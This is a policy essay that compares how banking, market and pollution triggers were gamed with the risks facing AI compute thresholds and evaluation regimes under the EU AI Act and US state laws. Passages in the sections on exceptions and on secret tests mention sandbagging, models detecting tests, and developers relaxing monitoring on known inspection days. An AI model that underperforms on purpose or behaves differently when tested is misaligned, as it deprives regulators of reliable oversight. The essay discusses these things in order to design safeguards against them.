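The banks that issued these bonds mostly chose capital ratios as triggers. Credit Suisse, then one of Switzerland's two largest banks, had issued about 16.5 billion francs' worth of Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds. The highest capital ratio that would trigger a write-off was 7%, and the bank had reported 14.1% at the end of 2022. The contracts also required a write-off in a "viability event", which depended on what the authorities did and decided.

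Depositors had been withdrawing money quickly from Credit Suisse for months when the Swiss central bank lent it 50 billion francs on March 15, 2023. On Sunday, March 19, the government announced that UBS would take over the bank. The same day the Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, ordered Credit Suisse to write off all of its AT1 bonds. FINMA (2023) explained that the bond contracts counted extraordinary government support as a viability event, and that the bank had just received loans with a federal guarantee. FINMA also relied on an emergency ordinance that the government had amended that day to permit the order.

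Investors were shocked mainly because shareholders received some compensation while the bondholders got nothing, whereas shareholders normally lose their money first in a bankruptcy. Prices fell sharply across the $275 billion market for such bonds, according to Kitco's *Swiss regulator defends its decision to write off AT1 bonds* (2023).

About 3,000 investors challenged the order. In October 2025 the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled in one of the cases that FINMA had acted unlawfully (*Unlawful write-off of AT1 capital instruments*, 2025). In the court's view, no viability event had happened, because Credit Suisse still met its capital requirements and the government's loans had given it cash rather than capital. The court also found the new part of the emergency ordinance unconstitutional, so FINMA had no other legal basis for its order.

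Bahar (2025), in *The Federal Administrative Court rules that depreciation is contrary to the law*, notes that Credit Suisse had written in an email that Sunday afternoon that the contracts didn't allow a write-off. But Bahar also gives the best argument for FINMA, which is that the bank was short of cash because customers no longer believed it was sound, and the withdrawals would eventually have consumed its capital too. The authorities judged that it could not survive the weekend without a large injection of capital. UBS agreed to the takeover only with a cushion of 25 billion francs, 16 billion of it from the write-off. Investors had also seen the danger, since the bonds were already trading at around 30% of their face value.

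If Bahar is right, a trigger based only on the ratio would not have fired when a major bank collapsed. The viability clause let FINMA act while the ratio still looked healthy, but the parties had not settled in advance whether emergency cash loans would count. Slaughter and May, a law firm, notes that UK and EU law doesn't require such clauses, because legislation already lets the authorities write off these bonds. That power still leaves room to argue about whether a bank was failing, but investors know who will decide.

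The case is still unresolved in Switzerland. FINMA (2025) announced that it would appeal to the Federal Supreme Court, and the Federal Administrative Court put the other cases on hold (*Suspension of AT1 cases*, 2025). In July 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit ruled in *Creditincome Limited v. The Swiss Confederation* (2026) that Switzerland was immune from the bondholders' suit, but it did not address whether the write-off was lawful.

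Two other decisions have favored the Swiss government. One upheld the use of emergency powers in the rescue, as described in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger* (Feller and Frey, 2026). *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026) reports that in October the same court reversed the Federal Administrative Court and allowed bonuses for senior Credit Suisse managers to be cancelled. The judges thought the lower court had interpreted the law too narrowly, according to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Streichung der CS-Boni* (2026). The bond case was still pending on October 22. The bonus ruling may help FINMA, but it can't settle what counts as a viability event under the bond contracts.

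### China's circuit breaker

A circuit breaker halts trading when prices move too far in a day, to give investors time to think. China introduced one for its whole stock market on January 1, 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies, rose or fell 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7% it stopped for the rest of the day.

On January 4, the first trading day, the index fell 5% in the early afternoon, which paused trading. Within minutes of trading resuming, the index was down 7% and the market closed. On January 7, both halts came in the first half hour, and investors had less than 15 minutes of trading all day. The regulator suspended the system that evening, after four trading days.

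Economists call the suspected cause a magnet effect. An investor who may need cash that day can't sell during a halt, so it is safer to sell before one. Each sale moves the index closer to the threshold, which gives other investors a reason to sell early too. Deng Ge, the Chinese regulator's spokesman, blamed this effect for speeding up the falls but denied that the circuit breaker was their main cause. Investors also had other reasons to sell that week, because the yuan was falling and a ban on share sales by large investors was due to expire on January 8.

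We can't separate these causes using only two bad days, but there is evidence from elsewhere. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, Cho, Russell and colleagues (2003) studied Taiwan, where no stock could rise or fall by more than 7% in a day. Prices accelerated as they neared the upper limit, but the evidence of a similar effect near the lower limit was weak. The study therefore gives stronger evidence of a rush to buy than of a rush to sell. It also concerns limits on single stocks, which investors can avoid by trading something else.

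*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) presents a theoretical model in which a circuit breaker lowers share prices, makes them more volatile and raises the chance that the market reaches the threshold. These effects come from investors responding sensibly to the risk that they won't be able to trade later, not from panic.

US experience suggests that the distance between thresholds matters. The US market pauses for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7%, pauses again at 13% and closes at 20%. In March 2020 the index fell 7% on four days but never 13%, and a working group set up by the exchanges concluded that the pauses had worked as intended. After the first US pause, prices had to fall another six percentage points to trigger the next one, whereas investors in China knew that a further two points would stop trading until the next day. The comparison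 is only suggestive, because the two markets differ in many other ways and the US government was intervening heavily in March 2020.

### Keeping a stress test secret

In a bank stress test, a supervisor estimates how much capital a bank would lose in a hypothetical severe recession. The Federal Reserve publishes the scenario each year, calculates the losses with its own models and uses the result to set part of each large bank's capital requirement. For years it kept important details of the models confidential. A bank that knew them could buy assets whose losses the models underestimate, and would then need less capital without being any safer.

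*Model Secrecy and Stress Tests* (Leitner and Williams, 2023) showed that keeping the supervisor's model secret can discourage useful lending, because a bank that can't predict its result may fear failing. In a hypothetical example, a set of loans would earn a bank $3 million, and failing the test would cost it $10 million. If the bank thinks making the loans carries a 40% risk of failing the test, its expected loss from failing is $4 million, more than the loans would earn. It therefore turns the borrowers away, even if the supervisor's model would have passed it. An easier test that cut the risk to 20% would make the loans worthwhile, but it would also let some riskier banks pass.

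Leitner and Williams found that revealing part of the model can be better than full secrecy, even when the supervisor is free to make the test easier. For example, partial disclosure is better when capital shortfalls do little damage, because gaming then matters less. The best policy therefore depends on how harmful it would be to pass a bank that should have failed.

A published model may also stop improving. The US regulator of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two huge mortgage companies, published the model for their stress test in 2001. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that the model greatly underestimated mortgage defaults, partly because the regulator never updated its estimates as lending changed. The test also assumed too mild a fall in house prices. The government had to take over both companies in September 2008.

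The Federal Reserve has nevertheless moved toward disclosure. In 2019 it began publishing more detail, including the loss rates its models gave for sample portfolios of loans. Banking groups sued in December 2024, arguing that the law entitled the public to comment on the models and scenarios. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve Board proposed to publish the models in full and take comments on them and on each year's scenarios. Michael Barr, a board member and its former head of bank supervision, voted against the proposal and warned that it would weaken the test. The banks' complaint is reasonable, since an error in a secret model can raise their requirements and they have no way to find it. Publishing the models would help outsiders correct errors but also help banks exploit them, and which effect is larger will depend partly on how quickly the Federal Reserve can change a model once banks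 have adapted to it.

### Late signals and reactive ones

| Trigger | Who can move the signal | How late it is | What happens near the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank capital ratio | The bank, through its capital and its accounting | Often a year or more after the first warnings | Some banks raise capital, and others can delay recording losses |
| Share price, for contingent capital | Anyone who trades the shares | Hardly at all | Expecting the trigger to fire can make it fire |
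| Credit Suisse's viability clause | The government, by granting support | As late as the authorities choose | Investors guess what officials will do |
| Stock index, for circuit breakers | All traders together | Not at all | Traders may hurry to trade before the halt |
| Stress-test result | The bank, by changing its assets | Looks ahead, if the model is good | Banks that know the model can buy what it underrates |

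Market prices were the quickest signals in these cases, but they also reacted most to the trigger itself. Capital ratios moved slowly, which made them harder for outsiders to manipulate but useless as an early warning. A supervisor can partly avoid this tradeoff by using several signals with different weaknesses, as GAO recommended.

Among AI triggers, the training compute figure is available early, and it doesn't rise or fall just because people expect a rule to apply, so it shouldn't produce the kind of spiral that a share-price trigger can. A capability evaluation is more like a capital ratio, because the company produces the figure and can influence when it shows bad news. Incident reports come latest, since most of the legal definitions require that harm has already happened.

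A bank can avoid a lower capital category by raising capital or by delaying the recording of its losses. Only raising capital serves the rule's purpose, as training a smaller model usually does when an AI developer wants to stay below a threshold. But raising capital is expensive for a weak bank, especially in a crisis, when banks are most tempted to delay recording losses.

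## Which safeguards carry over to AI, and what does each cost?

American bank supervisors could act against an unsafe bank before its capital ratio fell far enough to trigger the automatic rule, but they often waited. The European Commission has a comparable power over AI models below the compute threshold, and its value will also depend on whether officials use it. Other safeguards apply to the threshold, the test or the penalty.

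### Overriding the number

Under the AI Act, a provider can contest the presumption about models above 10^25 operations, and the Commission can designate a smaller model, but the state laws allow neither.

Contesting the classification is deliberately hard. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the provider bears the burden of proof and must meet all the obligations while it waits for a decision. It can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, using achieved or forecast benchmark scores, or that the model poses no systemic risk for some other reason. It can't rely on its safeguards, because the Commission regards a risk that needs constant mitigation as still present. The Commission can also withdraw an exception if the facts change or the provider's information proves misleading.

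This procedure limits false triggers and partly compensates for an outdated threshold. Under the guidelines, the level that counts as "the most advanced models" rises over time, so the provider of an unremarkable model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP can ask for an exception without waiting for the threshold to change.

But the procedure also brings test scores into a rule that didn't depend on them. Low scores help a provider's case for an exception, so the provider can gain from weak testing and sandbagging, neither of which would change a compute count. The moving standard is also a problem, because a provider's case gets stronger when a rival releases a better model, even if the provider's own model is just as able to help someone make a weapon as before.

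Designation covers models that the automatic trigger misses. The Commission can act on its own initiative or after a formal alert from a panel of scientific experts, using criteria that include benchmark results and the number of users. It could therefore designate a distilled model that took only 3 × 10^24 operations to train. However, the provider's duties start only when it learns of the decision, so a developer with a low count can still avoid them for the months between release and designation. A provider that crosses the threshold and fails to notify the Commission has these duties from the moment of crossing, and risks a fine. Six months after a designation, the provider can request a reassessment if new reasons have arisen, and it can ask again six months after a refusal, so the Commission may have to reassess the same model repeatedly.

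Suppose, with invented figures, that a compute threshold misses 20 of every 100 models it should catch, and officials catch half of those by designating them individually. That leaves 10 uncaught. If developers game the compute count so that the threshold misses 50, officials who still catch half will designate 25 and leave 25 uncaught. To do that, they must handle two and a half times as many cases. If they can still designate only 10, 40 models will go uncaught.

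Regulatory capacity is a constraint. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit has 36 people. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal Commission note listed work on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to set aside in 2026.

Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to providers on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. The office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build on other firms' models. Any of these could alert it to an unusually capable small model.

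There appears to be no public record so far of the European Commission designating a model below the threshold or accepting an exception. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, so a designation should eventually become visible, but an accepted exception might be visible only from the model's absence from that list.

The EU's Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, has the same structure, and the Commission has used both its power to exempt services that meet the numerical thresholds and its power to include services that don't. It accepted that Gmail, Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing should be exempt. It rejected ByteDance's arguments about TikTok, and the EU's General Court upheld that decision in July 2024. In April 2024 it designated Apple's iPadOS, which did not meet the thresholds, after an investigation of almost eight months.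 But at fourfold growth a year, the compute used for leading AI models would rise about 2.5-fold during an investigation that long.

Erben and colleagues suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their reported compute, which would shorten the search. This check would flag distilled models as well as models whose developers had undercounted their compute. Developers can't easily avoid it by hiding strong performance, because high public scores help sell the model. The check will become less useful if efficient training becomes so common that strong performance for little compute no longer stands out.

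### A slope instead of a notch

Designation does not remove the jump in regulatory burden at the 10^25 threshold. Lawmakers could reduce the incentive to stay below it by making the burden increase gradually.

In the earlier example, complying cost a developer $8 million, and training a model smaller than it wanted cost it (b/2)(x∗ − x)², where x is the size of the run in powers of ten, x∗ is the ideal size and b is $400 million. Now suppose the $8 million falls due evenly between 10^25 and 10^26, so a run halfway along the range costs $4 million. The developer shrinks its run until a little more shrinking would lose as much as it saves:

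b(x∗ − x) = $8 million

The gap x∗ − x is then 0.02 powers of ten, a cut of about 4.5%. At the notch, some developers cut their runs by up to 37%. The table also includes a compromise with four steps of $2 million each.

| When the $8 million falls due | Largest cut | Planned runs that shrink | Gain from reporting 10^25 when the truth is 1.05 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at 10^25 | 37% | Up to 58% above the threshold | $8 million |
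| In four equal steps, each a quarter of a power of ten apart | 21% | Up to 26% above each step | $2 million |
| Evenly from 10^25 to 10^26 | 4.5% | Nearly all in the range | About $170,000 |

If planned runs are spread evenly across the range, all three designs remove the same total amount of training, measured in powers of ten. The slope does less harm because it makes smaller cuts to more runs, and a large cut harms a developer disproportionately more than a small one.

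The last column matters more for gaming. A small lie or a favorable accounting choice near the notch can save a developer the whole $8 million, but under the slope it saves very little. However, the slope gives every developer in the range some reason to understate its compute. Using the whole 30% margin that the Commission allows in compute estimates would save up to about $900,000 almost anywhere in the range, so a regulator would have to care about accuracy at every size.

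Many duties, such as reporting an incident, also can't be imposed in part, so it is more practical to add duties in steps. A law might require notice at 10^25 operations, a full set of evaluations at 3 × 10^25, and an outside audit at 10^26.

The EU already has a rough version of graduated duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language, or images or video from text. Its provider must supply documentation and have a copyright policy. The duties for systemic risk start at 10^25 operations, a hundred times higher. The state laws also have steps, but the second depends on revenue. Duties still increase substantially at 10^25 operations in the EU and at 10^26 under the state laws.

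Another drawback of raising duties in steps with compute is that models with the lowest compute counts get the lightest duties, even though an efficient one may be as dangerous as a much larger model. Such a rule therefore also needs a power to designate individual models for stricter duties, whatever their compute count.

### Secret questions and random dates

Hiding part of a test makes it harder to prepare only for the test. The best evidence that a known schedule changes behavior comes from air pollution monitoring. Many American monitors of fine particles took readings only every sixth day, on a schedule the government published in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings to compare monitored days with the days between and found that pollution was about 1.6% lower on monitored days. Cities reduced it most when they were in danger of breaking the federal standard.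 Local governments also issued more air quality warnings on monitored days.

A gap of 1.6% is small, but a city can't easily move its traffic and factories from one day to another. Volkswagen could change its cars' behavior automatically, and its gap was far larger. An AI developer is more like Volkswagen, since it can easily change a model's instructions or monitoring for a single day.

Random inspection dates take away that opportunity. Suppose a developer runs its models without proper monitoring in five weeks of the year. If inspectors announce the five weeks in which they will visit, the developer can monitor properly in those weeks. If they instead choose five weeks at random and don't announce them, there is about a 41% chance that at least one visit falls in a week without proper monitoring.

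Choosing at random whom to inspect works less well. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the pollution regulator of Gujarat, India, covering 960 industrial plants. The regulator raised the inspection rate for a randomly chosen group to the prescribed minimum. These plants became more than twice as likely to be inspected and to be cited for violating standards, but their average emissions didn't fall significantly.

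The regulator had already been sending inspectors to the plants it thought were dirtiest. Duflo and colleagues estimated that the inspections it chose reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random. They also found that the regulator knew rather little about how much each plant emitted, so better information would have improved its choices.

A small AI evaluation unit should therefore mostly choose which developers to evaluate based on suspicion, and choose the dates at random. It is still worth choosing a few developers at random, because officials may overlook a company with a good reputation or good connections.

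Secrecy makes tests less fair to developers, who can't challenge flawed questions they haven't seen or plan for a standard they haven't been told. Regulators can limit the second problem by publishing which ability matters and what level calls for safeguards, while keeping the questions and test date secret. They could release the questions afterward so that companies can challenge them, but then they would have to write new ones.

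Brundage and colleagues recommend several protections that are in tension with each other. They want auditors to set their own criteria and protect those criteria against gaming, but they also want procedures to be transparent and reproducible wherever feasible. They would give companies structured opportunities to correct factual errors without letting them influence the conclusions. But a company that learns how an auditor reached a result, so that it can correct errors, also learns something about the next audit.

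Testing on a random date doesn't help if the model can detect tests. Evaluators would then need tests that look like ordinary work, or samples of the model's real use. Those samples may contain customers' confidential material, so evaluators would have to work under strict controls.

No AI law appears to require secret or randomly timed tests. According to Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026), the European Commission can run its own evaluations, and Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading laboratories. The Commission's *Call for participants* announces a January 2027 workshop on outside evaluators who work inside companies, including whether their access should be continuous, periodic or for a fixed term.

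Zou's result is a reason to prefer continuous access. A company can prepare for a visit if it knows when the visit will start and end, as with some of OpenAI's first assessments, which last six weeks or four months. A permanent team avoids this problem, but its members may grow too close to the company. The workshop may therefore also discuss rotating evaluators and making them wait before they take a job with a company they have assessed.

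Martino Lena suggests letting companies choose their methods but making the choices visible. A public taxonomy would show what each company means by "safe", which evaluations it treats as conclusive and when it stops testing. This would cost less than a secret test and would expose a company that changed its standard between models. An evaluator would still have to check the logs to see whether a company had followed its stated method.

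### Clauses against avoidance

A general anti-avoidance clause lets officials disregard an arrangement that follows the letter of a rule but defeats its purpose. The Digital Markets Act has a more specific clause, which forbids companies to split their services to stay below the Act's numerical thresholds. The AI Act has no equivalent for training compute, although the Commission's broad definition of a model stops developers from avoiding the threshold by giving later training a new name.

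Tax law shows how a broader clause might work. Under a 2010 American statute, a transaction qualifies for a tax benefit only if it meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from its tax effects, and the taxpayer has a substantial purpose other than saving tax. Otherwise, the taxpayer loses the benefit and owes a penalty of 20% of the underpaid tax, or 40% if they didn't disclose the relevant facts.

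A similar test for AI would be whether a developer would have trained its model the same way if no threshold existed. Stopping at 9.9 × 10^24 operations and handing the partly trained model to a friendly company to finish would probably fail this test. Distillation would often pass because it has a good commercial purpose, so the test would miss one of the most effective ways to keep the operation count low.

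The higher penalty for nondisclosure is worth copying. A developer that relies on a doubtful reading of the compute rules could disclose it to the regulator and face a smaller fine if the reading turned out to be wrong. Regulators would then learn about new avoidance techniques from the companies that invent them.

The main drawback is uncertainty. In 2009 Ford began importing vans from Turkey with cheap rear seats, and paid the 2.5% duty on passenger vehicles instead of the 25% duty on cargo vans. It removed the seats after the vans cleared customs. A US trade court ruled for Ford in 2017, and an appeals court ruled against it in 2019. Ford settled related penalty claims for $365 million in 2024, 15 years after the first imports. Judges disagreed even though the facts were simple. A dispute over whether a training technique had a genuine purpose would be harder to resolve, and the model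 would be obsolete long before the dispute ended.

There is little direct evidence of how much avoidance such clauses prevent, partly because a scheme that nobody attempts leaves no record. They also depend on a clear statement of the law's purpose. Yew and colleagues describe how seed producers responded to EU rules on genetically modified crops by using radiation and chemicals to breed plants with similar qualities. This defeated the rules' purpose only if they were meant to control the plants themselves rather than the technique used to produce them. The purpose of a compute law would be similarly unclear unless its text said that compute stands in for dangerous ability.

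### Counting related companies together

A developer can try to stay below a threshold by splitting its company, as well as by splitting a training run. When Japan introduced a value-added tax in 1989, it gave easier treatment to firms below a sales limit. Onji (2009), in *The Response of Firms to Eligibility Thresholds*, found that corporations then clustered just below the limit, as you would expect if large firms had separately incorporated parts of their business.

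California closes this route for its revenue test by adding affiliates' revenue to the developer's. The compute threshold needs less protection of this kind because it applies to a model, and the compute counted for that model is the same whichever subsidiary trains it.

It is still hard to decide which companies to count together when they have close ties but neither controls the other. A cloud company might own 40% of an AI laboratory, supply its chips and sell its models. If the law counts them together, a small laboratory can face extra duties because its investor is large, which may make investment harder to find. If the law counts only companies under common control, a large firm can fund a separate laboratory with little revenue and keep its stake just low enough to avoid being counted with it.

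### Penalties and second sources

A penalty for misreporting deters a developer only if the expected fine is larger than the gain. Suppose that understating its compute saves a developer €8 million. The Commission can impose a fine of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion risks €300 million, so even a 3% chance of detection makes the expected fine larger than the gain. A well-funded laboratory with almost no turnover risks €15 million, so the chance of detection has to be above 53%. The Commission may impose less than these maximum fines.

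Raising the chance of detection therefore matters most for small developers. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011) studied audits of randomly chosen Danish taxpayers. People rarely understated income that an employer or bank had also reported to the tax authority, but they often understated income that only they reported. Similarly, French firms near 50 employees understated their headcount on the tax form but not in their payroll records.

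AI developers report their own training compute, as the taxpayers who cheated most reported their own income. The EU requires developers to give the figure to two significant digits and describe how they estimated it, but it doesn't require a matching figure from the company that supplied the chips. Requiring one would probably reduce misreporting more than a larger fine would. Cloud customers would lose some confidentiality, and the requirement wouldn't cover developers that own their data centers.

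Severe penalties also affect honest companies. A developer whose best estimate is 9.5 × 10^24 can't be sure that the true figure is below the threshold. If it fears a large fine for an honest error, it may accept duties that it doesn't owe. The 30% allowance protects it, but also helps a dishonest company pass off a deliberate underestimate as an error, and no margin avoids both problems.

### Who moves the threshold, and when?

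A threshold that was reasonable when written can become outdated even if nobody games it. The EU's figure dates from 2023, and at fourfold growth a year, the compute used for leading models would have grown 64-fold by 2026. That growth is a reason to raise the threshold if it is meant to identify the leading models, but not if it is meant to mark a fixed level of danger. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) therefore advises lawmakers to state the outcome they want before choosing a number, and to be ready to change what is measured as well as the threshold's value.

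In the EU, the European Commission decides when to change the threshold. Article 51 of the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but sets no date for a review. After the Commission adopts a change, the European Parliament and the member states' governments have three months to object, which they can extend by another three.

The review has moved slowly. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported in July 2025 that the Commission would brief governments on its plans that September. The internal note from early 2026 listed the review among the year's priorities. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold. No change appears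 to have been made public since then.

Thresholds attract lobbying because each possible number helps someone. According to Bertuzzi, France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Erben and colleagues wanted 10^26 because the regulator has limited capacity. Whatever the motive, a threshold of 10^26 would exempt a European company training at 5 × 10^25 but not its largest American competitors. The same change can serve both a good purpose and a national interest, and no one can tell from the number alone which one decided it.

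Consultation gives companies a legitimate way to influence a rule, and it can improve the rule. The European Commission's *Recital 111* calls for the AI Office to consult scientists, industry and civil society about the threshold. After a public consultation in 2025, the Commission changed its draft figure for what counts as a general-purpose model to 10^23 operations. It explained that the smaller models among its original examples came from noncommercial researchers, who weren't typical of the developers the law should cover. Publishing this reason lets outsiders judge whether it was sound.

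One of the two ways Erben and colleagues propose to reduce delay is a review twice a year, which would consider how many models the threshold covers, what recent models can do and how much more efficient training has become. Frequent reviews keep the threshold current, but they give lobbyists two chances a year to influence it and make it harder for developers to plan a training run that takes many months.

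The other is a threshold that moves automatically, such as one always set at a tenth of the largest known training run. No official could delay a change, and developers would find it harder to aim just below a threshold that might move before they finished training. But the largest developer would be setting the threshold for everyone. If the record rose from 5 × 10^26 to 3 × 10^27 operations, the threshold would jump from 5 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26, and a model trained with 10^26 would no longer be covered, although nothing about it had changed. Erben and colleagues suggest following the overall trend instead, which would make such jumps smaller.

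Neither version accounts for gains in software efficiency. If the threshold rises fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold, as Rahman assumes, a model just below the threshold can have the equivalent of twelve times the compute of one just below it a year earlier. Such an automatic threshold suits a rule meant to watch the leaders, but is a poor fit for one meant to catch every model with a given dangerous ability.

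California's schedule is fixed, but its decisions take longer. The Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027 and don't appear to be public yet, and the Legislature would have to act on them. Ordinary California statutes take effect on January 1 of the year after they are enacted, so a recommendation made now might not change the law before 2028 unless lawmakers pass an urgent bill or meet in special session. Companies would have that year to argue for a different number.

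### Matching safeguards to manipulations

| Manipulation | Safeguard | Use in AI rules so far | Main cost or new opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining ability without adding to the count | Designation below the threshold, with checks on models that do unusually well for their compute | EU only; no public case | Needs staff; duties start late; developers of small models face uncertainty |
| Staying just below the threshold | A slope or several smaller steps | Partly, through the EU's two compute levels and the states' revenue test | Accuracy matters at every size; efficient models get light duties |
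| Giving training work another name | A broad definition of the model and an anti-avoidance clause | The EU has the definition but no clause | Long disputes; techniques with a commercial purpose still pass |
| Dividing a company | Counting affiliates together | California, New York and Illinois, for revenue | Hard cases where firms are close but neither controls the other |
| Dividing a training run among cloud providers | Shared records of large computing jobs | Hardly at all | Less confidentiality for customers; false alarms |
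| Misreporting compute | Fines and a second report from the chip supplier | Fines only | Honest developers near the threshold may comply unnecessarily |
| Preparing for a known test | Secret questions and random dates | No legal requirement | Companies can't challenge questions in advance; used questions need replacing |
| Choosing weak tests | Independent evaluators with access to logs, and published testing choices | Mostly voluntary | Evaluators may depend on the company for access |
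| Reading an incident definition narrowly | A lower bar with a short first notice | Voluntary US guidance | More reports that don't matter |
| Seeking an undeserved exception | Burden of proof on the provider, with duties continuing meanwhile | EU | Low test scores become useful to the provider |
| Lobbying over the threshold, or delaying its update | Scheduled reviews with published reasons, or an automatic formula | Yearly review in California; no fixed date in the EU | Less predictability; a formula can follow the leaders and lose track of danger |
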